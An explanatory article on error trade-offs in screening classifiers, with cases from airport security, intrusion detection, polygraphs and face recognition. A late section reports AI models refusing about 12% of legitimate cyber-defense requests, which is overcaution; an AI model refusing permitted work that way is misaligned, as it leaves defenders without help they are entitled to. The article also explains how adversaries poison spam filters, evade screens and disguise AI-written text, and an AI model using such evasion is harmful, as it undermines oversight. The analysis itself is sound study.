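# Error trade-offs in screening classifiers under adversarial pressure

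## What a screening classifier is and the two errors it makes

A screening classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that examines a large number of items, scores each one, and flags those that score high enough for somebody to act on. The items may be airline passengers, email messages, computer files, network log entries, or requests to an AI model. Nearly all of them are harmless, and the screen is meant to find the few that are not without a careful human examination of every item. Because the judgement is quick and rests on partial evidence, the classifier makes two kinds of error: it lets some harmful items through and flags some harmless ones. How many it makes of each depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the people behind the harmful items do if they know about the screen and want to get past it.

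There are too many items to examine each one carefully. The Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?* reported that in September 2001, 1.6 million people flew in the United States every day, and that the usual check was a perfunctory X-ray of the carry-on bag, a walk through a metal detector and, very occasionally, a hand search. Computers produce items even faster. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a modest site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It could generate a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) a day. One or two attempted intrusions would leave about ten records each among them, and a single security officer, probably with other duties, would have to answer the alarms.

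A screening system must also do something with the items its classifier picks out. A mail filter moves them to a spam folder, which the recipient may never open. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor and Fingal (2007) took how rarely Google's users felt the need to check that folder as evidence that few good messages ended up there, but users who never check it won't find the good messages that do.

The weak part of airport screening before 2001 was what happened to passengers after they were selected. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a 2004 staff statement, describes how airlines ran a program called CAPPS on each passenger's ticket data. On 11 September, CAPPS selected eight of the nineteen hijackers, including Mohamed Atta when he checked in at Portland, and two more were selected because their identification was inadequate. Selecting just over half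 was not bad, given how little information the program had about each passenger. But selection affected only checked bags, which the airline scanned for explosives or held until the passenger had boarded. The rules reflected the Federal Aviation Administration's view that the main danger was a bomber who did not intend to die. Selected passengers went through the checkpoint like everyone else, so selection had no effect on the four selected hijackers who had checked no bags.

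### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier gives each item a number called a score, and a higher score means that the item looks more harmful. For example, SpamBayes, a mail filter used as a case study in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), scores each word based on how often it has appeared in earlier spam and in earlier legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of the words in a new message into one score for the message, compares that score with two cut-offs, and labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Most of what follows needs only one cut-off, called the threshold. The classifier flags items that score above the threshold and passes the rest. The items exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary.

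An item is either harmful or benign, and the classifier either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Two of them are correct. A benign item that the classifier flags is a false positive; a harmful item that it does not flag is a false negative. Five quantities follow from counting the outcomes:

- The false positive rate is the number of flagged benign items divided by the number of all benign items.
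- The false negative rate is the number of missed harmful items divided by the number of all harmful items.
- The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, or one minus the false negative rate.
- The base rate is the share of all screened items that are harmful.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

The names of these rates vary by field. Axelsson calls the false positive rate the "false alarm rate" and precision the "Bayesian detection rate", while medical researchers call the detection rate "sensitivity". Each rate's denominator matters more than its name. A false positive rate of 1% means that the classifier flags one in a hundred benign items, not that 99% of its alarms are right. When harmful items are rare, nearly all of the alarms may be wrong.

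Either error is easy to eliminate by itself. In *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides on computer security, Young leaves students to work out why. A detector can catch every attack by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Neither detector is useful, and the difficulty is keeping both errors low at once.

### A million items, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose a classifier screens a million items, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. (This is an easier case than Axelsson's, whose assumptions give 20 harmful records in a million.) The scores of the 999,900 benign items follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the harmful items follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of 3. The model comes from signal detection theory, where the problem is to decide whether a signal is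 present amid random noise (Flach, 2007, *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis*). Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, but these assumptions make it possible to calculate the error rates exactly.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At a threshold t, the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t), the share of the benign curve above t. The false negative rate is Φ(t − 3), the share of the harmful curve below t.

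Now set the threshold at 2. A benign item sets off the alarm only if it scores more than two standard deviations above the benign mean, and 1 − Φ(2) is 0.023, or 2.3%. A harmful item escapes if it scores more than one standard deviation below the harmful mean, and Φ(−1) is 0.159, or about 16%. The classifier therefore catches 84 of the 100 harmful items and misses 16. It also flags 22,748 benign items, so that only about one flagged item in 270 is harmful. Thresholds on either side of 2 give different counts:

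| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged | Benign items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 158,639 | 841,261 |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 22,748 | 977,152 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 1,350 | 998,550 |

Each column moves in only one direction because lowering the threshold adds items to the flagged set and never removes any. The harmful items added reduce the misses, while the benign ones are new false positives, and in this example there are some of both between any two thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches 14 more harmful items but also flags almost 136,000 more benign ones. Raising it from 2 to 3 eliminates more than 21,000 false positives but lets another 34 harmful items through.

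The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection) plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives this as the conventional form. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point. In the example, the threshold of 2 gives the point at a 2.3% false positive rate and 84% detection. A classifier that assigned scores at random would produce a straight diagonal, on which the detection rate always equals the false positive rate.

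The slope of the curve at any threshold is the increase in the detection rate per unit increase in the false positive rate. It equals the likelihood ratio at that score, which is how many times more probable the score is for a harmful item than for a benign one. For the two bell curves in the example, the ratio at score x is e^(3x − 4.5), which is about 90 at a score of 3, 4.5 at 2, and 0.22 at 1. As the threshold falls, each additional percentage point of false positives therefore adds less detection, from about 4.5 points near a threshold of 2 to about 0.2 points near a threshold of 1.

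Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve. Lowering both errors together requires a better classifier, one that puts the scores of the two classes further apart and so lifts the whole curve. If the harmful items in the example had a mean score of 4, a threshold of 3 would still miss 16 of them but would flag 1,350 benign items instead of 22,748. The classes can only be separated so far, because some harmful items look like benign ones in everything the classifier measures.

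According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined the use of lie detectors to find security risks among employees, how often each error occurs depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate. An appendix measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the threshold is set to detect half of the real risks, a test with an accuracy of 0.80 produces about three times as many false positives as one with 0.90, and a test with 0.60 produces about eight times as many. The classifier in the million-item example scores 0.98 on the same measure, which is very good, but it still flags more than 22,000 innocent items.

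### Screening against an adversary

All of these calculations treat the harmful items as a fixed population with a mean score of 3. In medicine that is often a fair assumption. A disease does not try to pass a medical test, so a laboratory that has measured a detection rate of 84% can expect a similar rate next year. Smugglers, however, study the scanner. The mean of 3 then describes only what they packed before they learned how it works, and a detection rate measured on old seizures may be a poor guide to the next shipment. People also try to beat polygraphs. The National Research Council's *Validity and Its Measurement*, a chapter of its polygraph report, counts people who use countermeasures among those likely to give false negatives. Truthful but very anxious people are likely to give false positives without trying to influence the test.

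Huang and colleagues describe the contest between defender and attacker as a game in which the defender moves first by choosing a learning method. The attacker, who may know that choice, then decides how to tamper with the training data, the items that the finished classifier will judge, or both. The damage depends on what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve.

An adversary who knows the model can calculate an item's score without submitting it. Few adversaries know that much. Any spammer could read the public source code of SpamBayes, for example, but its word scores also depended on the mail each copy had learned from. Other adversaries have no inside knowledge and can only submit items and see what comes back. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that a classifier that a cloud provider rents out may return either a label alone or a measure of confidence. The measure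 of confidence is in effect the score, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's experience of fighting abuse, advises against returning it. From a label alone, the adversary learns only yes or no, but there is a market even for that. Bursztein describes underground services that let criminals test a malicious file against antivirus products before releasing it. Huang and colleagues recommend that designers assume the adversary knows the learning method, as cryptographers do with ciphers. They add that assuming the adversary also knows all the features and all the data would be too pessimistic for most systems.

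The most obvious way for an adversary to get past a classifier is to change the item being screened. Bursztein describes a spammer who padded messages to Gmail users with a hidden part full of reputable domain names. Such changes have limits, because the sender of an email controls its text but not the information that mail relays add on the way. If a classifier keeps learning from its users, an adversary can manipulate the training data instead. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail.

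Abusers can also buy more attempts. When companies limit how much each account or internet address may submit, abusers buy both in bulk on black markets. In the million-item example, if each attempt had an independent 16% chance of passing, ten attempts would give an 83% chance that at least one got through.

Most adversaries want harmful items to pass, as the hijackers of 2001 did, but some want information first. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that al Qaeda's agents had taken surveillance flights, inside the United States and abroad, and used what they saw to refine the plan. They took those flights to learn what screening would stop, which a passenger carrying nothing prohibited could do at little risk.

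Still other attackers want the screen to make so many mistakes that its owner stops using it. A user whose filter keeps marking legitimate email as spam is likely to switch it off, which lets the real spam through. The evidence for this aim comes mainly from research. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an adversary who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. Bursztein's field reports describe attackers with a narrower aim, who give fake approval to other people's legitimate content in the hope that Google will penalise the owners. These attackers want the screen to keep working, because they need it to produce a false positive against a victim they have chosen.

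## How the threshold, the base rate and the costs set the error rates

Statisticians have two standard rules for choosing the threshold when the population is fixed. The Neyman-Pearson rule starts from the highest false positive rate that the operator will tolerate. The Bayes rule starts from the base rate and the cost of each kind of error. Both set a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but they can give very different thresholds for the same classifier.

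### A ceiling on false positives

An airport with enough staff to search one passenger in a hundred must, in effect, keep its false positive rate to about 1%. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that a classifier catches the most harmful items within such a limit if it flags those with the highest likelihood ratios, with the cut-off lowered until the false positive rate reaches the limit. In the million-item example, the rate reaches 1% at a threshold of 2.33, where the likelihood ratio is about 12. The classifier then catches 75 of the 100 harmful items and flags 9,999 benign ones.

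No other test that uses the same measurements can catch more harmful items while flagging at most 1% of benign ones. Suppose a second test flags some items that the first one passes. The first test already flags the full 1% of benign items, so the second must pass some items that the first one flags. Say the swap involves 0.1% of the benign items. The items that the second test stops flagging all have a likelihood ratio of at least 12, so they include at least 1.2% of the harmful items. The items it flags instead have ratios below 12, so they include less than 1.2% of the harmful items. The second test therefore has a lower detection rate, and the same reasoning works for a swap of any size.

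The proof applies to a threshold on the likelihood ratio. A threshold on the score does equally well only if a higher score always means a higher ratio, as it does in the example. If harmful scores were much more spread out than benign ones, an unusually low score would also be suspicious, and the best test would flag both ends of the range.

An operator can also mix two thresholds by choosing between them at random for each item. The mixture's error rates lie on the straight line between the two operating points, closer to the point for whichever threshold the operator uses more often. Axelsson uses such lines to check new detectors, though he does not recommend building a detector this way. If a new detector's operating point falls below a line between two existing points, a random choice between the old settings would do better.

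The Neyman-Pearson rule does not use the base rate. A 1% limit on the false positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33 even if only one of the million items is harmful. The operator would then accept about 10,000 false positives for a 75% chance of catching that item.

### Putting a price on each error

Under the Bayes rule, the operator should flag an item when the expected cost of passing it exceeds the expected cost of flagging it. Flagging incurs a cost only if the item is benign, so its expected cost is the cost of a false positive times the probability that the item is benign. Likewise, the expected cost of passing the item is the cost of a false negative times the probability that the item is harmful.

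Those probabilities depend on the base rate as well as the score. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that an item is harmful are the base rate divided by (1 − base rate). According to Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the score are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Rearranging the comparison of costs then gives the rule, which is to flag an item when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false positive × (1 − base rate)) / (cost of a false negative × base rate)

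The example has 9,999 benign items for every harmful one, so if a false negative costs about 10,000 times as much as a false positive, the right-hand side is 1. The likelihood ratio, e^(3x − 4.5), equals 1 at a score of 1.5, so the threshold is halfway between the two means. At this threshold, the classifier catches 93 harmful items, misses 7 and flags 66,801 benign ones. If each false positive costs one unit, the errors cost about 134,000 units in total. Moving the threshold to either 1 or 2 would raise the total to about 181,000.

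An item that scores exactly 1.5 is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random from the million. The operator still flags it because one miss would cost as much as 10,000 needless checks. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold would rise to 4.57, and the classifier would flag about six harmful items and two benign ones. A tenfold increase in either the relative cost of a miss or the base rate lowers the threshold by about 0.77.

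### How many alarms are right

Bayes' theorem also gives the precision. The share of all items that are both harmful and flagged is the base rate times the detection rate. The share that are benign and flagged is (1 − base rate) times the false positive rate. Therefore

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

At a threshold of 2 in the example, the probability that a flagged case is a true positive is 0.0001 × 0.841 divided by (0.0001 × 0.841 + 0.9999 × 0.0228), or about 0.37%. The last column below gives the cost of a miss, measured in false positives, that would make each threshold the best choice under the Bayes rule.

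| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Precision | Cost of a miss, in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 158,639 | 0.06% | 44,800 |
| 1.5 | 93 | 66,801 | 0.14% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 84 | 22,748 | 0.37% | 2,230 |
| 3 | 50 | 1,350 | 3.6% | 111 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 33% | 5.5 |

At a threshold of 4, a third of the alarms are correct, but 84 of the 100 harmful items get through. An operator who chooses this threshold to keep the alarms credible is acting as if a miss were only five or six times as bad as a needless check. That might be reasonable when screening for junk mail, but it would be hard to defend when screening for bombs. An operator who has never weighed the two errors against each other still makes this trade-off by setting a threshold, whether it falls on a row of this table or between two rows.

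### False alarms in intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used the precision formula to argue that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for people with and without a disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy.

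He then applied the formula to his small computer site, which produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 0.002%. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, and 67% of its alarms are right. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, at the same false positive rate, 58% are right. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are right even with perfect detection.

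The detection rate matters less than the false positive rate because it cannot exceed 100%. A detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can improve by a factor of 1.4 at most, whereas its false positive rate may be too high by a factor of ten or a thousand. In Axelsson's example, halving the detection rate from 100% to 50% lowers the precision from 67% to 50%, while a tenfold rise in the false positive rate lowers it to 17%.

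How precise the alarms need to be depends on the person who answers them. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of them being false, but he had no experiments on security officers to go by. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people would have stopped trusting the device by that point.

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. In the 2000 version of his paper, he compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. They included all the anomaly detectors he plotted, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or program. Three others came close to the requirement: a program called RIPPER that learns rules from examples, a statistical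 model of sequences of system calls, and the best performer in an evaluation sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson was cautious about all three. The DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, and export restrictions kept him from examining its data. He concluded that researchers had not shown whether detectors could meet the requirement in practice.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is also less certain than the reasoning behind it, because it assumes that ten records make up one event. If each event covered more records, there would be fewer chances for a false alarm each day, and the site could tolerate a higher rate per event. The limit on daily false alarms does not depend on event size. If there are two intrusions a day and at least half of the alarms must be right, the detector can raise at most two false alarms a day, however much harmless activity the site produces.

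### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council worked through a similar case in its review of polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies, and assumed an accuracy of 0.90, which was higher than it believed polygraphs could achieve. As in the million-item example, the model used two bell curves of equal width, but an accuracy of 0.90 puts them about 1.8 standard deviations apart instead of 3.

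| Aim of the threshold | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Keep false positives low | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the lower threshold, the test flags about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. At the higher one, that number falls to about 20 and the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is a very poor guide when harmful cases are this rare.

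The base rate matters more here than the accuracy or the threshold. The Council considered a polygraph with an accuracy of 0.80, set to catch half of the people who lie. If police use it only on suspects, half of whom are guilty, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being a liar. If an agency uses the same test on a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is lying, that chance is 0.4%.

Several agencies seemed to have chosen a high threshold, which the National Research Council calls "friendly". The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people examined, about 3%, had given significant responses or provided substantive information. Friendly thresholds miss most spies, but lower thresholds, which flag more people, also do harm. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which effectively suspended the officers concerned, in some cases for years.

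In the table, moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches six more spies but brings another 1,559 loyal employees under suspicion, or about 260 for each additional spy. An agency should therefore prefer the lower threshold only if it considers a missed spy worse than 260 false accusations.

The Council would not say whether missing a spy is that bad, because it saw no scientific basis for putting some of the costs and benefits, such as morale at the laboratories and a slightly better chance of catching a spy, on a single scale. It did say what makes each error more or less serious. Turning away a nuclear physicist probably harms both the government and the applicant more than turning away a baggage screener. Missing a spy is worse when the job gives access to more sensitive information.

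An organisation can also limit the harm done by people its screening misses. A commission headed by John Hamre had recommended changes in management and technology that would make espionage at the laboratories harder to carry out and easier to detect. The Council pointed out that these changes, if they worked, would reduce the damage done by spies whom the screening missed. Under the Bayes rule, if each miss does less damage, a higher threshold is justified, and fewer people are falsely accused.

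### Weapons scanners and face recognition

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested Evolv weapons scanners at 20 subway stations. According to police figures reported in ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, 2,749 scans over 30 days found 12 knives and no guns, and produced 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%. That rate is a share of all scans, but nearly all the riders were harmless, so the false positive rate must be almost the same. At that rate, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

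The police would not say whether the 12 knives were illegal blades or tools that riders may carry, such as pocket knives. The scanners' precision was therefore somewhere between zero, if all 12 were permitted, and about 9%, if all 12 were illegal.

The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure". The false alarms support that view better than the absence of guns does, because even a perfect scanner finds no guns if nobody carries one past it. The 2,749 scans also don't show that guns are very rare on the subway. Even if the scanner were perfect and the riders were a random sample, finding no guns would be compatible with one rider in 900 carrying one, at the 95% confidence level. The sample may not have been random, because riders with guns had a good reason to refuse the search, and the police did not disclose how many people refused.

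London's Metropolitan Police has achieved a far lower false positive rate with live face recognition. Its cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, which held roughly 17,000 entries in early 2026, and alert officers when a match scores at least 0.64. Here, "harmful" means that the person is on the list. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 74 deployments from January to March, with a total of 747 alerts from an estimated 1.29 million faces. The police confirmed five of the alerts as false and listed another 14 as true but unconfirmed. That is about one confirmed false alert per 257,000 faces, well below the rate Axelsson required. Precision was between 97% and 99%, depending on how many of the unconfirmed alerts were true.

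Only 358 of the 747 alerts ended in an arrest, partly because the watchlist includes people whom officers merely want to check, such as sex offenders living under court restrictions. Precision would therefore be 48%, rather than 97%, if it counted only people whom the police went on to arrest. The log cannot give a detection rate under either definition, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without setting off an alert.

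British Transport Police got a very different result from a similar screen. According to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and received one alert, which was false. One alert is too few for a reliable estimate, but a false-alert rate of one in 500,000 is at least as good as the Metropolitan Police's, even though the precision was zero. The transport force had begun with a more limited watchlist, which may help explain why the system found nobody on it. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time.

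The harm from a false alert also depends on whether it is measured for the police or for the person flagged. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, out of more than three million faces scanned. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes, so the false alerts took almost no police time. But the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) described the case of Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had misidentified in February 2024. He called the stop "intimidating" and "aggressive", and he is taking part in a legal challenge against the police. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. The police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but a single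 false positive rate for everyone scanned cannot show whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

### What the rules take for granted

Using the Bayes rule requires knowing the costs, and the rule assigns the same cost to every false positive. In practice the hundredth false alarm of the day may cost more than the first, because reviewers have limited time and patience.

The base rate is usually a guess. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. The National Research Council observed that nobody ever knows the base rate in a screening programme, and gave a rough guide from the FBI's history, in which one major spy had been caught among perhaps 100,000 agents. The base rate may also change with the threshold, if a stricter screen discourages some people from trying. The Council thought polygraph screening might be useful as a deterrent even where it was unreliable for detection.

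Both rules also assume that harmful items will keep scoring as they did when they were measured. In the DARPA evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors had not seen before. Axelsson warned that vendors could not keep a commercial detector's signatures secret, and that cleverer intruders would vary their methods to avoid them. A person wanted by the police can avoid the cameras at a London station, because British Transport Police puts up signs about them and offers another route to anyone who prefers not to be scanned.

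Suppose the people behind the harmful items in the million-item example lower the items' mean score from 3 to 2, while the operator leaves the threshold at 1.5. The classifier now catches 69 of the 100 harmful items instead of 93. It still flags 66,801 benign items, so the total number of alarms falls by only 24, from 66,894 to 66,870, and the operator has little chance of noticing the change.

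## Bayes error: the mistakes no threshold can remove

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because some harmful items have the same scores as some benign ones. The Bayes error is the lowest average error that any classifier can achieve with the given features and base rate. A better algorithm can reduce a classifier's error to this limit but not below it.

### Adding up the smaller group

Suppose the operator sorts the million items into narrow bands by score. A classifier that sees only the score must treat everything in a band alike. If it flags the band, it is wrong about the benign items there, and if it passes the band, it is wrong about the harmful ones. The best rule is therefore wrong about whichever group is smaller. Adding up the smaller groups over all the bands and dividing by the number of items gives the Bayes error. As the bands become infinitely narrow, the sum becomes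 an integral:

Bayes error = ∫ min(b × h(x), (1 − b) × g(x)) dx

Here b is the base rate, and h(x) and g(x) are the densities of harmful and benign items at score x, shown in the example as the heights of the two bell curves. If a classifier measures many features, x stands for all of them together.

To measure the overlap by itself, statisticians often give the two classes equal weight, as if half of all items were harmful. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the difference between them, so the integral simplifies to

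Bayes error at equal weights = (1 − total variation distance) / 2

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of items. For the set of items a classifier flags, the difference is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Total variation is therefore the largest gap between those two rates that any classifier can achieve. It is 0 when the two classes have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap.

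In the example, the gap is widest at a threshold of 1.5, where the two curves cross. The detection rate there is 93.3% and the false positive rate 6.7%, so the total variation distance is 0.866 and the lowest possible error at equal weights is 6.7%.

### A tiny error from a nearly useless screen

With the true base rate of 100 harmful items in a million, the Bayes error is far smaller, at about 0.0097%, but much less informative. The best threshold when the two errors count equally is 4.57. At that threshold, the classifier catches only six of the harmful items and makes about 97 errors in a million, so it hardly improves on a screen that flags nothing, which would make 100.

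The Bayes error can never exceed the base rate, because a rule that flags nothing is wrong only on the harmful items, so its error rate equals the base rate. Even a classifier that scored items at random would have a Bayes error of only 0.01% here. A low Bayes error may therefore mean that the classes are easy to tell apart, or only that harmful items are rare.

The overlap matters again once errors are weighted by how bad they are. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the two curves have almost equal weight. Flagging nothing would then give a loss of a million units, and flagging everything would give almost the same, compared with about 134,000 at the best threshold. The classifier therefore reduces the loss by about 87%, which is again the total variation distance. For an operator who weights errors this way, the equal-weight error of 6.7% is a much better guide to the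 screen's limits than the 0.0097%.

### Missing information and real overlap

The Bayes error depends on what the classifier measures. If the operator in the example adds a second measurement, independent of the first and just as informative, the best combined score puts the two means 4.24 standard deviations apart instead of 3, and the equal-weight minimum falls from 6.7% to 1.7%. A new feature can never raise the Bayes error, because the best rule can leave it out, but it lowers the error only if it adds new information. A larger model that reads the same text may get closer to the Bayes error, but it doesn't change it.

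Some of the overlap would remain no matter how closely the classifier examined an item. Suppose 1,000 people use the same words to ask an AI model how a piece of malware keeps running after a restart, and ten of them are attackers. A classifier that receives only the text must either refuse the 990 defenders or help the ten attackers, because the information that distinguishes them is outside the request.

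In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, measured how often AI models refuse to help such defenders. They used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned contest, so every refusal was a false positive.

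The models refused 291 times, or 12.2% of the total. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. It also varied by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing a system's weaknesses) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These totals include vague answers and advice to consult a professional as well as plain refusals. A program identified them by matching phrases and may have misjudged some. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary written for Scale's website, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, which overstates how often the models gave no help.

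The study measures refusals that the models learned in training, not the decisions of a separate screening classifier with a threshold its operator could adjust. The data also included no attackers, so the study gives a false positive rate but no detection rate. It therefore can't show how much of the 12.2% was unavoidable.

Some of the error was probably avoidable. An attacker has less use for advice on hardening a system than for an analysis of malware, yet the models refused hardening requests most often. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. But the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of requests contained those terms, so about 250 of the 291 refusals were for requests without them. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation, the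 area under the ROC curve was 0.57, little better than chance. Using a numerical summary of each request's meaning gave 0.83. The models seem to have refused whatever resembled an attack in meaning, whether or not it used attack vocabulary.

Models refused students who said they were authorised 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers removed the claim from those requests but kept the tasks the same, the rate fell to 13.7%. Treating the claim as a warning sign may be reasonable. Anyone can type that they are authorised, and if attackers do so more often than defenders, the claim has a likelihood ratio above 1 and should raise suspicion. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. A credential that the provider can check would be better evidence, because an attacker can't produce one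 just by typing.

### Evidence from outside the request

Legitimate and harmful requests also overlap in biology, where the stakes are higher. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, screens biology requests with classifiers, but it acknowledges that people who intend harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

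In such cases, how someone uses the service can be more informative than the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the scientists in the biology cases had evaded regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic closed the accounts but withheld the scientists' names, partly because it was unsure of their aims.

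Anthropic did not assert that any of the researchers in these five cases intended harm, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. In each case, it suspected a link to the government or military of a restricted country, or had found that the researcher deliberately concealed their location and identity. One scientist had asked for help with a grant application for virus research that could have contributed to a vaccine, and the institution behind the request was one of the reasons for suspicion. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described the combination of sensitive work and concealment as enough for Anthropic to shut the accounts.

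Bayes' theorem shows how much concealment can add to the evidence from a request's text. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who make a certain request means harm, and that everyone words it the same way. The likelihood ratio of the text is then 1, so reading it more closely won't help. If concealment is 100 times as common among those who mean harm, it raises the probability that a request is harmful from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. About 99 of every 100 people flagged for concealment would still be innocent, including some who use it only because the service is unavailable where they live.

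An operator who closes accounts on such odds is weighing the harm of wrongful closures against the harm of missed abuse. Anthropic also had a simpler reason to close these accounts, because evading its regional restrictions broke its terms whatever the researchers intended. No one has established what they intended, so the closures cannot be counted as either true or false positives.

Honest users can also supply evidence beyond the text they send. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification separates two people who send the same text, provided it is harder for someone who means harm to obtain than for a legitimate researcher.

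A provider may also learn more by looking at several requests together. Anthropic found that some weapons developers had spread their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Each session might have a likelihood ratio close to 1 even when the whole project has a high one. Some of the overlap then comes from judging one session at a time.

### Can anyone detect text written by AI?

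A dispute over detecting AI-written text turned on the same question of how much evidence a classifier may combine. In this setting, the "harmful" class consists of text that an AI model wrote, whatever its content. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the area under any detector's ROC curve. If TV is the total variation distance between AI-written and human-written text, then

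area under the ROC curve ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows from the definition of total variation (TV). A detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 100%. The best possible ROC curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises parallel to the diagonal until it reaches 100%, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

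With a total variation of 0.1, no detector can have an area above 0.595, which is close to guesswork. An area of 0.9 requires a total variation of at least 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that an adversary can use an advanced model to imitate human writing, which brings the two distributions closer and weakens even the best possible detector. They made an exception for models whose developers build in a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, because the total variation can then be large even when the text reads like a person's.

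Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but thought the conclusion too conservative for practical use, because a detector often has more than one sentence to judge. If all the sentences come from the same source, the total variation between collections is larger than between single sentences, and it approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows.

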